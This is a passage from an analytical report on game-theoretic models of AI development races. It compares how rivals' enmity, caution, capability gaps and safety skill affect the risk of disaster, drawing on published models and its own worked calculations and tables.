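In numerical examples with three players, one leader with two followers is the safest arrangement when enmity or low-tech performance is fairly low, and a three-way tie is safest when both are high. For values in between, two leaders and one follower can be safer than either. The number of racers near the front therefore doesn't determine the risk, and neither does the size of the gap.

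A third racer makes tied states less willing to keep waiting. If three tied states all wait, each expects to lose 2e/3, compared with e/2 when there are two. By the same reasoning as before, three states keep waiting only if e(1 − σ₁) is at most 1.5δ₁, compared with 2δ₁ for two. Stafford and colleagues suspect that extra competitors would add to the danger because each has less hope of being the first to reach a version that is both safe and effective.

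Their main results also hold if a disaster harms only the state that caused it, or if no level of knowledge makes the technology completely safe. A more important assumption is that a deployment's chance of settling the race doesn't depend on how far behind the state is. They expect different behaviour if a large enough lead could end the race by making the follower give up. Corner-cutting would then probably peak just before the lead reached that size.

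A reckless follower is also less of a threat in models where it has little or no power to cause a disaster. Roussel and colleagues find a range of cases, which they call Subversion, where the leader pauses because it will probably win anyway and the follower races, hoping to overtake it. In their model, a racing state causes a disaster only if it wins, and then 15% of the time. The risk is therefore 15% multiplied by the follower's chance of winning, which is lower than the 15% risk when both states race.

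In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, a follower cannot cause a disaster. The danger comes from advancing the most capable technology, so it makes no difference whether the other firm is close behind. In their later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a leader that is level with the safety threshold can slow to the pace of safety work while the follower develops at full speed. There is no risk before the follower catches up, or afterwards if both firms keep to the safe pace.

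Which assumption fits AI better depends on the kind of disaster. If the main fear is that a system becomes too capable for anyone to control, the leader's system is the main concern. If a less capable system could also trigger a war or fall into terrorists' hands, the follower can endanger everyone without first catching up.

### Should outsiders try to change the gap?

If a hostile follower is about to gamble, the model seems to imply that other countries could either help the follower catch up, so that it can compete without being reckless, or help the leader get so far ahead that the follower gives up. Stafford and colleagues mention both options but warn against reading their results too generally. They think it may be better to build institutions that create trust between the rivals, or to use rewards and penalties to dissuade both from deploying a particularly risky technology. They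 see the analysis mainly as a way to identify dangerous moments in a race.

This caution is reasonable because a follower with no realistic chance of winning is often harmless, but is expected to become more reckless as it starts to catch up. Aid that stopped halfway could therefore create the capable but frustrated follower it was meant to prevent. Outsiders would also need to know how bad each side thinks defeat would be compared with disaster, which is much harder to observe than a lead in chips or model performance.

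A lead can also help in a way the model leaves out. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of restraint between two countries, a lead gives the leader time to respond if the other country breaks an agreement, because the follower must first close the gap. The same analysis finds that more time is needed when the stakes favour the leader, but it doesn't work out whether a wider lead helps overall.

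## What changes when caution, enmity and capability vary independently?

In the model of Stafford and colleagues, a hostile follower made a capability gap dangerous, while a hostile leader mattered much less. Most versions of the basic model cannot show whose values matter because they give every racer the same values. The nearest published result is Proposition 8, a short extension by Emery-Xu and colleagues.

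### What Proposition 8 shows

In the model, two states have the same enmity but can differ in how bad they think a disaster would be. Each state's view is drawn from the same distribution, independently of its capability. According to the proposition, the worse the states think a disaster would be on average, the higher the expected safety of the race, or it stays the same. This holds whether each state knows neither state's capability, only its own, or both.

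Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to be more cautious than autocracies because democracies tend to take more care to limit casualties in war. If so, races are riskier in a world with more autocracies. Part of the extra risk comes from races between a democracy and an autocracy, where the democracy responds to its less cautious rival by choosing a lower safety level than it would against another democracy.

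The paper's *dᵢ* should be read as the value a state still has after a disaster, although the text introduces it as the factor by which a disaster reduces the value of the race, which sounds like a cost. The paper gives democracies the lower *dᵢ* and associates a higher expected "disaster value" with more risk, and both statements make sense only on this reading. The "cost" in the proposition therefore rises as the paper's *dᵢ* falls, and it corresponds to *d* in this report, where a high *d* means a cautious racer.

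The average cost of disaster also leaves out which actor is more cautious. It is the same whether a cautious democracy leads a less cautious autocracy or the autocracy leads the democracy. Proposition 8 treats these two races alike, but under the payoffs one can be much more dangerous than the other.

### One number for a racer's values

A racer's payoffs are 1 for its own safe win, 1 − *e* for a rival's safe win and −*d* for a disaster. Adding the same amount to every payoff, or dividing them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which choice is best. Adding *d* gives 1 + d, 1 − e + d and 0. Dividing by 1 + d then gives

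1 for its own safe win, 1 − r for a rival's safe win, and 0 for a disaster, where r = e/(1 + d)

Adjusted enmity, *r*, is the only measure of a racer's values that affects its behavior in the model. A racer with e = 0.5 and d = 0 has an *r* of 0.5, and so does one with e = 1 and d = 1. The second racer dislikes both defeat and disaster more, but the two behave identically. Enmity can exceed 1 without making a racer prefer disaster to defeat. A state with e = 1.5 and d = 2 would rather have no race at all than see its rival win, but its *r* is still 0.5.

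In the game of careful and hasty developers at the start, both developers had an enmity of 0.6, so their *r* was 0.3 when *d* was 1 and 0.15 when *d* was 3. On the new scale, rushing past a careful rival scores 0.9 and staying careful scores 1 − *r*/2. Rushing is therefore better only if *r* is above 0.2, so the pair with *d* = 1 rushed and the pair with *d* = 3 had no reason to.

With adjusted enmity, racer *i*'s expected payoff becomes

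Pᵢsᵢ + Pⱼ(1 − rᵢ)sⱼ

This is the payoff in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with *r* in place of *e*. With that substitution, their formulas still hold for racers who share the same level of caution, whatever that level is.

Enmity is in the numerator because it measures what a racer gains by winning. If both racers have the same safety level *s*, winning instead of losing is worth *es*, whatever the value of *d*, because a disaster is equally likely and equally bad either way. Caution is in the denominator because giving up safety turns some of a racer's safe wins into disasters, each of which lowers its payoff by 1 + *d*.

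A model in which players cannot choose how safely to deploy gives a very different answer. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, studies two players who decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. Each compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy first, assuming the timing and the chance of disaster are the same either way. The harm from a disaster therefore cancels out of the comparison, and Tan concludes that even an enormous shared catastrophe would not deter the players. That conclusion follows if a player can choose only who deploys, but not if it can also choose how safely to deploy, because its own precautions then change the chance of disaster.

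Some models take the extreme case of *r* = 1, where a rival's safe win is exactly as bad as a disaster. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) uses this assumption and lists it among its model's main limitations, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Relaxing it could make states in that model more tempted to break an agreement, because the prospect of defeat helps deter them from racing. In the basic model, by contrast, the race has already started, and a lower *r* makes a racer act more safely for any given choice by its rival.

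Halving a racer's enmity reduces its *r* from 1 to 0.5, as does raising its *d* from 0 to 1. Halving *r* again by raising *d* alone requires a *d* of 3, and the next halving requires a *d* of 7. Evidence that a disaster would be worse than expected therefore has the largest effect on racers who started with little caution.

A single number is enough only because the model has three outcomes. A fourth outcome, such as a race that nobody finishes, would require a second number, and so would a cost of competing. If racers pay for computing power, dividing the payoffs by 1 + d also shrinks that cost, so a cautious racer acts as though computing power were cheaper relative to the stakes.

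### Why the leader's own values can drop out

When capabilities are public and the better performer always wins, the leader in the basic model chooses gap/e, the highest safety level at which the follower still accepts defeat. Accepting defeat is the follower's decision, so if the racers have different values and know each other's, the leader chooses

gap/r, up to a limit of 1, where *r* is the follower's adjusted enmity

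With a gap of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 if the follower's *r* is 1 and 0.6 if the follower's *r* is 0.5. The leader's own *r* does not appear in the formula, so a leader that greatly fears disasters chooses the same safety level as one that barely considers them.

Even a very cautious leader would not raise its safety level above 0.6 to, say, 0.8 if the follower's *r* is 0.5. The follower has a safety level of 0.3 and is only just losing, so any extra precaution by the leader would let the follower win. The winner's safety level would then be 0.3 instead of 0.6, so even a leader with no enmity, which cares only about avoiding a disaster, would rather win.

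The leader's values have no effect because the better performer is certain to win, so a tiny difference in performance decides the race. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a forum post, describes this as a cliff in the payoffs. A racer just short of winning gains a lot from a very small cut in safety, and small differences in how much it values safety cannot outweigh that gain. The post recommends models in which a racer that spends less on capability can still win by luck.

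### Adding luck

If luck plays a part, as in the contest success function, racer *i* raises its chance of winning, Pᵢ, by m Pᵢ Pⱼ ε when it cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. Each extra win gives it sᵢ instead of (1 − rᵢ)sⱼ. But the cut also costs it ε in the races it would have won anyway, which happen with probability Pᵢ. Setting the gain equal to the cost and dividing by Pᵢε gives

m Pⱼ (sᵢ − (1 − rᵢ)sⱼ) = 1

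If the left side is less than 1 even at full safety, the racer chooses full safety. Otherwise, this condition and the same one for its rival determine both safety levels. The forum post derives an equivalent rule without assuming a particular formula for the chance of winning. Under that rule, a racer should move resources from safety to capability if the proportional loss of safety, divided by the proportional gain in its chance of winning, is less than the proportion of value it would lose if the rival won instead.

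The following results are new calculations from these conditions, with m = 10 and a capability gap of 0.2:

| Leader's r | Follower's r | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Leader's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 65% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 59% | 74% |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 76% | 59% |
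| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 69% | 51% |

Readers can check the second row by hand. The follower's condition is 10 × 0.594 × s = 1, so its safety level is 0.168. The leader's condition is 10 × 0.406 × (s − 0.5 × 0.168) = 1, so its safety level is 0.330. The leader's performance therefore exceeds the follower's by 0.2 − 0.330 + 0.168 = 0.038. At m = 10, that margin gives the leader a 59.4% chance of winning, as assumed.

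The second and fourth rows contain the same two racers in opposite positions. The risk is 74% if the racer with the lower *r* leads and 59% if the racer with the higher *r* leads. It is 67% if both racers have the average value, 0.75.

These numbers fit the democracy and autocracy of Proposition 8. Suppose both states have an enmity of 1, and the democracy values a disaster at −1 and the autocracy at 0. Their adjusted enmities are then 0.5 and 1. The average value they place on a disaster is the same whichever state leads, but the probability of a disaster is about 14 percentage points higher when the democracy leads. This comparison ignores what either state would do with a technology that worked.

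In the first row, where both racers have an *r* of 1, halving the leader's *r* reduces the risk from 76% to 74%, while halving the follower's reduces it to 59%. A government or foundation that could make only one racer more cautious would reduce the risk far more by choosing the follower, even though the leader is more likely to build the technology.

The direction of the result doesn't depend on m = 10, although the size of the difference does. For the same gap and the same two racers, the risks are:

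| Decisiveness | Racer with r = 0.5 leads | Racer with r = 1 leads |
|---|---|---|
| m = 2 | 4% | 0% |
| m = 5 | 50% | 36% |
| m = 10 | 74% | 59% |
| Best performer always wins | 80% | 60% |

### Pressure and selection

One of the two forces in these races is pressure from the follower. A follower that badly wants to win takes few precautions, so it performs better than its capability alone would suggest, and the leader has to cut its own safety to stay ahead. In the table, a leader with an *r* of 1 and a mild follower is safer (0.43) than a leader with an *r* of 0.5 and a fierce follower (0.33).

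The other force is selection. Racers who give up safety more readily win more often, so the winner tends to be less careful than the average racer. The effect is clearest when capabilities are equal. If one racer has an *r* of 1 and the other an *r* of 0.5, the first wins about 60% of the time. With a capability gap of 0.2, a racer with an *r* of 1 is 8 or 9 percentage points more likely to win than if both racers had an *r* of 0.75, whether it leads or follows.

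Writers on AI risk often describe selection as stronger than this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns of a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. It cites a 2020 study that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. The curse fits a technology that any one of many groups could release. Selection is weaker in a race between two equally capable developers, where a racer with an *r* of 1 wins only 78% of the time at m = 10, even against a rival with an *r* of 0.

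Selection also adds little to the total risk. In the tied race between racers with *r* = 1 and *r* = 0.5, their safety levels are 0.25 and 0.29. These are close because each racer responds to the other, so which one wins makes little difference to the risk. The total risk is 73%, the same to the nearest tenth of a percentage point as in a tie between two racers with *r* = 0.75.

For the race with a gap of 0.2, pressure and selection can be separated by holding the leader's chance of winning at 67%, its value when both racers have an *r* of 0.75, and changing only the safety levels. The risk would then be 72% if the racer with the lower *r* led and 60% if the racer with the higher *r* led. Pressure therefore explains about 12 of the 14 percentage points between the two arrangements, and selection explains the rest. Selection raises the risk when the racer with the higher *r* is behind, because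 that racer is then much less safe than the leader. When that racer is ahead, selection slightly lowers the risk, because the leader is then the safer racer despite its values.

The average value of *r* is only a rough guide to risk, though. A tie between racers with an *r* of 0 and an *r* of 1 carries a 51% risk, compared with 60% if both have an *r* of 0.5. Average caution is even less reliable. With an enmity of 1, two tied racers who both have a *d* of 0.5 face a 70% risk. If one has a *d* of 0 and the other a *d* of 1.2, average caution is higher, but the risk is 72%. Extra caution brings smaller and smaller reductions in *r*, so the second racer's gain does not make up for the first racer's loss. The safest reading of Proposition 8 is therefore that risk falls when states in general become more cautious, but that a rise in average caution does not always lower it.

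Some experimental evidence points to both forces. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, winners tended to choose the unsafe option more often than losers, and a separate test of participants' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The first finding partly follows from the game's rules, because an unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps and a safe choice only 1. The second is weak evidence about caution, because the test measured willingness to gamble and the danger in the game threatened only the player who took the risk.

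### A careful racer that also fears its rival's carelessness

Caring about safety does not free a racer from competition. Setting *r* to 0 in the condition above gives

sᵢ = sⱼ + 1/(m Pⱼ)

A racer that has no preference about who wins still chooses its safety level in response to its rival's. If the rival takes fewer precautions, its win is more likely to end in disaster, so the racer has a reason to compete.

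The forum post works through a similar case, in which a developer doesn't mind who succeeds but faces a reckless rival that is ahead. As the developer moves resources into capability, its chance of winning rises steadily to one half and its safety falls steadily to the rival's level. The developer should put more into capability as long as its chance of winning is below one quarter. This threshold doesn't depend on how reckless the rival is, because a more reckless rival makes winning more valuable but also makes imitating it more dangerous. The post first gave the wrong condition, and this one comes from a reader's correction in the comments, which the writer of the post accepted.

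There is also a limit to how much safety a racer will give up to compete with a safe rival. According to the condition, a racer should always add precautions if its safety level is below (1 − *r*) times its rival's. A racer with an *r* of 0.5 therefore never gains by being less than half as safe as its rival. A safer rival always removes the incentive to race only if *r* is 0, although the forum post seems to suggest that this holds in general.

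Tan describes a related effect among racers who each believe that their own precautions are better than their rival's. The larger the disaster they fear, the more eager they are to deploy first, so concern about safety speeds up the race. In the model with adjustable safety, greater caution also makes winning more attractive to the safer racer. But its stronger effect is to discourage cutting safety, so a more cautious racer always chooses a higher safety level against any given rival.

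### When helping the careful racer backfires

If the racer with the lower *r* were given more chips or talent, the obvious hope would be that the race became safer. The calculation supports that only for large amounts of help. Starting from a tie at m = 10, the risks are:

| Size of the lead | Racer with r = 0.5 leads | Racer with r = 1 leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 75% | 68% |
| 0.2 | 74% | 59% |
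| 0.4 | 64% | 35% |

Giving the more careful racer a lead of 0.1 raises the risk slightly. That racer increases its safety from 0.29 to 0.30, but its rival drops from 0.25 to 0.20 and still wins half the time. At a lead of 0.2, the race is about as dangerous as the original tie, and only a larger lead makes it clearly safer. Giving the lead to the less careful racer instead reduces the risk even when the lead is small, because that racer no longer needs to cut corners and its more careful rival is not inclined to cut many in response.

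In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager found the same pattern in a richer model. Developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a disaster −*d*, and *d* can differ between developers. In their examples, one developer's *d* is twice the other's, and a subsidy halves the price of computing power for the developer that receives it. For many settings, subsidising the less cautious developer, the one with the lower *d*, made the outcome safer than subsidising the more cautious one.

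They also attribute this to pressure. Helping the cautious developer pushes the other to cut corners, and the cautious one may be unable to make up for this. Helping the less cautious developer, which is more sensitive to pressure, relieves that pressure.

This agreement is encouraging because the two models differ in several ways. In the main version of Jensen and colleagues' model, either developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. The chance of winning depends on the ratio of the developers' performance instead of the difference, and racers pay for what they use. But the support is only partial. When only the winner can cause a disaster, as in the basic model, one of their examples favours subsidising the less cautious developer only if better performance makes safety moderately harder to achieve. In other examples, subsidising the more cautious developer is better. Jensen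 and colleagues solved the model numerically at selected points, and they describe their claims as robust observations rather than strict mathematical results.

Their abstract recommends subsidising a developer that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors. This does not contradict the results above, because they use "safety-conscious" to mean believing that safety is difficult to achieve, which is a belief and not a difference in *d*. Even under that definition, helping a developer that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can reduce safety. They also find that a large enough subsidy to any one developer brings the risk close to zero, because its competitors can no longer keep up. A very large lead has the same effect in the calculation here.

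### If caution and capability go together

Proposition 8 assumes independence, so for the two racers above with a gap of 0.2, each is equally likely to lead. The average risk is then 66.5%, close to the 67.4% for two racers who share an *r* of 0.75. A model that gives everyone average values can therefore predict the average risk quite well but get the risk wrong in nearly every individual race.

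A correlation between caution and capability also changes the average risk. The risk rises to 70% if the more careful racer leads three times out of four, and to 74% if it always leads. It falls to 63% if the more careful racer leads one time in four. The racers' values and the gap between them are the same in each case, so the difference comes entirely from how often the more careful racer leads.

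It is unclear which way the correlation runs in practice. If the democracies in a race are both more cautious and richer, cautious states will tend to lead. But a developer that badly wants to win may spend more on chips and staff, which would put high-enmity racers in front. The model cannot represent this second case because it treats each racer's capability as given, unaffected by how much the racer wants to win.

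For the same reason, a correlation between caution and enmity could matter. A government that would see defeat as a threat to its existence may also dread a catastrophe more than other governments. Its high *e* and high *d* would partly cancel, leaving an ordinary *r*, so two states with very different speeches and strategy documents could behave almost identically in the race.

### Where the calculation could fail

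The weakest assumption may be that racers can adjust safety by small amounts. Roussel and colleagues let states choose only between pausing and racing, and argue that governments decide this way. Their model assumes that every state would lose the same amount in a disaster, but the payoffs are easy to solve for states with different values of *r*.

With m = 10 and a gap of 0.2, a leader facing a racing follower pauses if its own *r* is below about 0.43. It has a 62% chance of winning even while pausing, and a sufficiently careful leader prefers that to an 88% chance with a 15% risk of disaster. The follower races against a pausing leader if its *r* is above about 0.22. Here are the results for two pairs of racers:

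| Values of r | More careful racer leads | Less careful racer leads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.3 and 1 | 6% | 15% |

In the first pair, both states race regardless of which one leads. The second pair reverses the earlier result. A careful leader pauses and accepts a 38% chance of losing, whereas a less careful leader races. The leader's own values now matter because it must either keep the pause or give it up entirely, and cannot respond to pressure by reducing its safety slightly.

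Adding time to a model can have a similar effect. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, the leader can wait for safer technology, and the follower may catch up with or overtake the leader before anyone wins. Neither is possible when racers make a single simultaneous choice.

Racers who choose repeatedly can also differ in how much they care about the future, which *r* does not capture. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms that care more about the future (those with a lower discount rate) are more likely to keep to the pace of safety work. Two developers with the same caution and enmity might therefore behave differently because one needs revenue this year. When both firms are level with the safety threshold and discount the future heavily enough, permanent racing is the only equilibrium.

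The calculation also assumes that each racer knows the other's *r*. A leader can choose gap/r only if it knows how badly the follower wants to win. If it guesses wrong, it may cut safety too much or lose the race. Racers may also have reasons to misrepresent their caution and enmity.

The finding that the follower's values matter most therefore holds most strongly in a decisive, one-off contest where developers can cut testing by a few days or skip a few checks. It is weakest where the main decision is whether to stop, because a careful leader that is able to pause may make the race much safer.

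## Does it matter whether a racer is good at speed or good at safety?

Two developers can slow down equally for safety but get very different protection if one is more skilled at safety work. Tan calls the speed lost to safety work an "alignment tax", and Jensen and colleagues call it a safety tax. In the basic model, the tax is the same for every racer.

Most later models also keep the tax equal across racers. Stafford and colleagues let states differ, but in their model a state with more knowledge is both more capable and safer, so skill at speed and skill at safety cannot vary separately.

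### Adding safety skill to the basic model

A racer with safety skill *q* has performance k = x − s/q. The results below, like this section's other calculations, are new and come from the published payoffs.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability and skill, and the best performer always wins. A leader with safety level s_L gives up s_L/q_L of performance. To overtake, the follower must give up slightly less than s_L/q_L − gap, which buys it a safety level of

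q_F × (s_L/q_L − gap)

That is also its expected payoff from overtaking. If it accepts defeat it expects (1 − r)s_L, where *r* is the follower's adjusted enmity. The leader picks the highest safety level at which the follower still accepts defeat:

s_L = gap / (1/q_L − (1 − r)/q_F)

If the result is above 1, or the denominator is zero or negative, the leader chooses full safety. When both racers have a skill of 1, the formula reduces to the earlier gap/r.

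With a gap of 0.3 and a follower's *r* of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6 when the two are equally skilled. A leader that is 1.25 times as skilled as the follower can maintain full safety, since 0.3/(0.8 − 0.5) = 1. But if the follower is twice as skilled as the leader, the leader's safety level drops to 0.3/(1 − 0.25) = 0.4.

Skill at safety helps the leader because the leader can use it to add precautions without losing its lead. The same skill makes winning more attractive to the follower. If the leader's safety level is 0.6, a follower with ordinary skill could overtake only with a level just under 0.3, and so would gain nothing by doing so. A follower with twice the skill could overtake at almost 0.6. The leader has to cut its own safety until the follower no longer gains by overtaking. Because the follower then loses the race, nobody benefits from its better safety methods.

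The follower doesn't benefit either. Its expected payoff is half the leader's safety level, and that payoff falls from 0.3 to 0.2 when the follower's skill doubles. The follower would be better off convincing the leader that it was bad at safety.

A very hostile follower is an exception. If *r* is 1, the follower's skill disappears from the formula and the leader chooses q_L × gap. Such a follower has already dropped every precaution, so it doesn't matter how good its precautions would have been.

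### A skilled follower and a fast follower

So far, being good at safety seems to have much the same effect as being good at speed. Doubling the follower's skill at safety cuts the leader's safety level from 0.6 to 0.4, and so does narrowing the gap from 0.3 to 0.2. Their effects differ once luck plays a part, because the follower then sometimes wins, and the safety of its technology matters.

With the contest success function, a racer's best choice satisfies the same condition as in the previous section, except that the right-hand side is its skill instead of 1:

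m Pⱼ (sᵢ − (1 − rᵢ)sⱼ) = qᵢ

The table shows the risk of disaster when the gap is 0.3, both racers have an *r* of 0.5, and the leader has ordinary skill.

| Follower's skill | Best performer always wins | Some luck (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 41% |
| 1.25 | 50% | 45% |
| 2 | 60% | 42% |
| 3 | 64% | 14% |

A small advantage in skill for the follower still raises the risk, because it puts more pressure on the leader without making the follower much safer. With twice the skill, the follower has a safety level of 0.61 to the leader's 0.56 and wins 39% of the time, which roughly cancels the extra pressure. With three times the skill, the follower can be fully safe and wins more than half the time. A follower that was only faster, with a gap of 0.2 and ordinary skill, would leave the risk at 51%.

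The claim that a follower's skill makes outcomes worse depends on the follower rarely winning. It is least reliable in a new field, where decisiveness is probably low.

Even when the best performer always wins, a race can have a second equilibrium if the follower is good enough at safety. In this equilibrium, the follower wins without any risk and both racers are better off. It exists when the leader's *r* is below 0.2 and the follower has twice the leader's skill, because the leader would then rather lose to a fully safe follower than overtake at a safety level of 0.8. If the leader's *r* is 0.5, the follower needs at least five times the leader's skill.

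Of the published models covered here, Jensen and colleagues' model comes closest to separating the two abilities. Each developer has one number for how well it turns computing power into performance and another for how well it turns computing power into safety. They mostly explore the first. They compare two developers, one of which gets twice as much performance from the same computing power, and ask which should get a subsidy.

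The answer depends on whether better performance makes safety harder to achieve. If the effect is strong enough, subsidising the more productive developer is better for safety, because that developer faces less pressure. If safety is easy to achieve and either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the less productive one is better, because both are willing to invest in safety and a wider gap would push the less productive one to neglect it.

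None of their four main claims compares developers that really differ in safety skill. The fourth comes closest, but its developers disagree only about how hard safety is, and one of them is wrong.

### When everyone gets better at safety

Safety methods spread, so all racers may improve together. Economists worry that this could lead to risk compensation, which means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. For example, drivers who wear seat belts may drive a little faster.

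The basic model with equal skill contains no risk compensation. If *q* rises by a quarter for both racers, each gives up as much performance as before, and every safety level rises by a quarter until it reaches 1. Winning becomes more valuable because the winner's technology is more likely to be safe, but each unit of performance gained by cutting corners also reduces safety by a quarter more than before, and the two effects cancel.

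That result depends on the model's linear trade-off. In Gan's scenario with three labs, when safety research is more productive, an extra month of delay removes less risk, so labs have less reason to wait. Making safety research 25% more productive would cut the risk from 75% to 63% if labs kept their old pace. Instead, they raise the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. Gan assumes the starting risk, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the exact percentages.

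The Safety-Performance Tradeoff model, built by Robert Trager and four co-authors in 2022, allows a larger effect. It starts from a curve showing the best performance companies can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough makes systems safer at any given level of performance, but companies may respond by moving along the curve to riskier, more capable systems. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that this response can cancel the entire safety benefit.

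The exception is a company for which extra performance is already prohibitively expensive. It has nothing to gain by taking more risk, so any improvement in safety makes it safer. Companies that care little about safety are most likely to be in this position. Small breakthroughs may therefore improve safety most at the least careful companies, while a company that was holding back for safety may use the improvement to speed up.

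Neither that announcement nor GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* mentions companies with different levels of skill. Both describe a breakthrough that reaches everyone, and the announcement has only a single curve. As they present it, the model therefore cannot show what happens when only one company becomes safer.

### How safer technology can raise the total risk

Modeling Cooperation considers it highly unlikely that a breakthrough would leave the world worse off than before. Stafford and colleagues find that it can, and this is one of the two main results of their model. An improvement in a state's most powerful version of the technology can tempt the state to deploy that version when it would otherwise have waited or used the tamer one.

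Stafford and colleagues' first proposition covers two tied states and assumes that the tame version carries little risk and works moderately well. As the powerful version becomes safer, nothing changes at first because neither state is using it. At some threshold the states start to deploy it, and the total risk jumps. Further safety improvements then reduce the risk. The proof covers only ties, but the numerical calculations show the same pattern when one state is ahead.

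In one example, a leader and a follower have an enmity of 0.3, and each state risks causing a disaster every time it deploys the most powerful version of its AI. When that risk is above about 20%, both states wait, and they use the tame version only if the follower catches up.

Between about 17% and 20%, tied states would use the powerful version. The leader foresees this and no longer wants to give the follower time to catch up, so it deploys its tame version immediately, even though that version is no safer than before. Below about 17%, both states deploy the most powerful version they have at every stage.

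Stafford and colleagues show the resulting risks as charts. Working them out from the payoffs gives these figures for the whole race, again using the safest equilibrium where there are several:

| Risk each time a state deploys its most powerful version | Total risk, enmity 0.3 | Total risk, enmity 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.7% | 26.7% |
| 18% | 9.4% | 19.3% |
| 16% | 17.1% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 10.7% | 10.7% |

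At an enmity of 0.3, reducing the danger of each deployment from 25% to 16% makes a disaster more than four times as likely. The chance of disaster cannot return to the original 3.7% within the range of the example. Even if the powerful version became almost as safe as the tame one, with a 5% risk, the chance of disaster would still be above 5%.

At an enmity of 0.6, the same improvement reduces the total risk from 26.7% to 17.1%. The states hate losing so much that they were already deploying the powerful version when the risk per deployment was 25%, so the improvement doesn't change their choice. A similar jump occurs at this enmity only when the risk per deployment is above 30%. Risk compensation is therefore mainly a problem among rivals who are still holding back the powerful version. Higher enmity makes safety research more likely to help, though it never makes the race safer.

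Much of the effect comes from states choosing between a few distinct versions, so a small improvement can cause a large change in behaviour. This doesn't happen in the basic model, because racers adjust their safety gradually. Stafford and colleagues give the example of autonomous weapons. They wrote in 2022 that major powers had held back from fielding fully autonomous robotic weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and that partial progress on safety might persuade governments to deploy them while substantial risks remained.

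### When accidents cost the developer money

All these models assume that greater safety reduces performance. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) instead studies a case in which safety makes a product more profitable. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. An agency loses money or reputation if its chatbot gives customers bad legal advice. Both the provider and the firms can pay for extra safety training. Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks and assumes that a firm's accidents don't directly harm its rivals.

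Competition tends to increase safety spending here, and firms generally invest more than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little because it recovers only part of the benefit through its fees.

Each firm has a target for the total amount of safety training behind its product:

target = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1 + β))

Here *b* is the accident cost that training can reduce, β is how quickly it falls with more training, *A* is how sensitive the firm's profit is to its costs, and λ is the price of a unit of safety work. The firm has a target level of safety work and pays for whatever part of it the provider has not supplied. If the provider does more, the firm does less by the same amount, so the product becomes no safer until the provider's work alone exceeds the target. This is complete risk compensation, but the firm never cuts back by more than the provider adds.

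Tsoy's main model treats all firms as identical. An extension gives each firm its own *b* and *A*, so firms can differ in their production costs and in how much accidents cost them. A firm with more to lose from accidents aims for more safety. A more efficient producer does too, because it sells more and each sale could lead to an accident. Its rivals then sell less and aim for less safety. This resembles the race model, where a stronger leader can be safer and a stronger rival makes everyone else less safe.

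The price of safety work, λ, is the same for every firm even in the extension, so firms still don't differ in safety skill. The formula suggests, though, that with β = 1, a firm that paid half as much for safety work would aim for about 1.4 times as much of it. Its rivals' targets would stay the same, at least in Tsoy's approximation, where no firm's safety spending depends on another's. A firm's skill threatens its rivals only when it can help the firm win something they then lose.

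Tsoy's model probably describes competition between companies whose chatbots might embarrass them better than it describes a race to superintelligence. A developer may well face both situations at once, and be good at preventing accidents that customers notice but not at preventing a disaster.

### Sharing safety research with a rival

Suppose one racer discovers a method that makes it 25% more skilled at safety. With a gap of 0.3 and an *r* of 0.5 for both racers, the risk of disaster depends on who has the method:

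| Who has the method | Best performer always wins | Some luck (m = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither racer | 40% | 41% |
| Only the leader | 0% | 13% |
| Only the follower | 50% | 45% |
| Both racers | 25% | 26% |

If the leader discovered the method, sharing it with the follower raises the risk. The risk is still lower than if neither racer had the method, but the leader could have been much safer had it kept the method to itself. This counts against the view that safety research should always be public.

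If the follower made the discovery, sharing it cuts the risk roughly in half. When the best performer always wins, sharing also raises the follower's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.375, because the follower was going to lose anyway and now loses to a safer leader. A safety researcher at a trailing lab therefore has a stronger case for publishing than one at the leading lab, provided the work doesn't also make systems more capable.

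The leader has less reason to withhold the method from a more hostile follower. If the follower's *r* is 1 instead of 0.5, sharing the method makes no difference to the risk when the best performer always wins. When luck plays some part, sharing reduces the risk slightly, from 64% to 62%. The follower was already taking large risks, and the method makes it a little safer when it happens to win. Helping a milder follower is more dangerous because it might have accepted defeat without the method.

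Stafford and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different way. In their model, safety research is more likely to backfire between rivals with low enmity, because they have more restraint to lose. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share results until the work can make powerful weapons much safer, or concentrate on making a less powerful version safe so that states will use it instead. Both suggestions require researchers to know what the rival is currently refusing to deploy, and why. If it is holding back for fear of an accident, a modest safety improvement might be enough to make it deploy.

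## Does a developer with better goals make the race safer by joining it?

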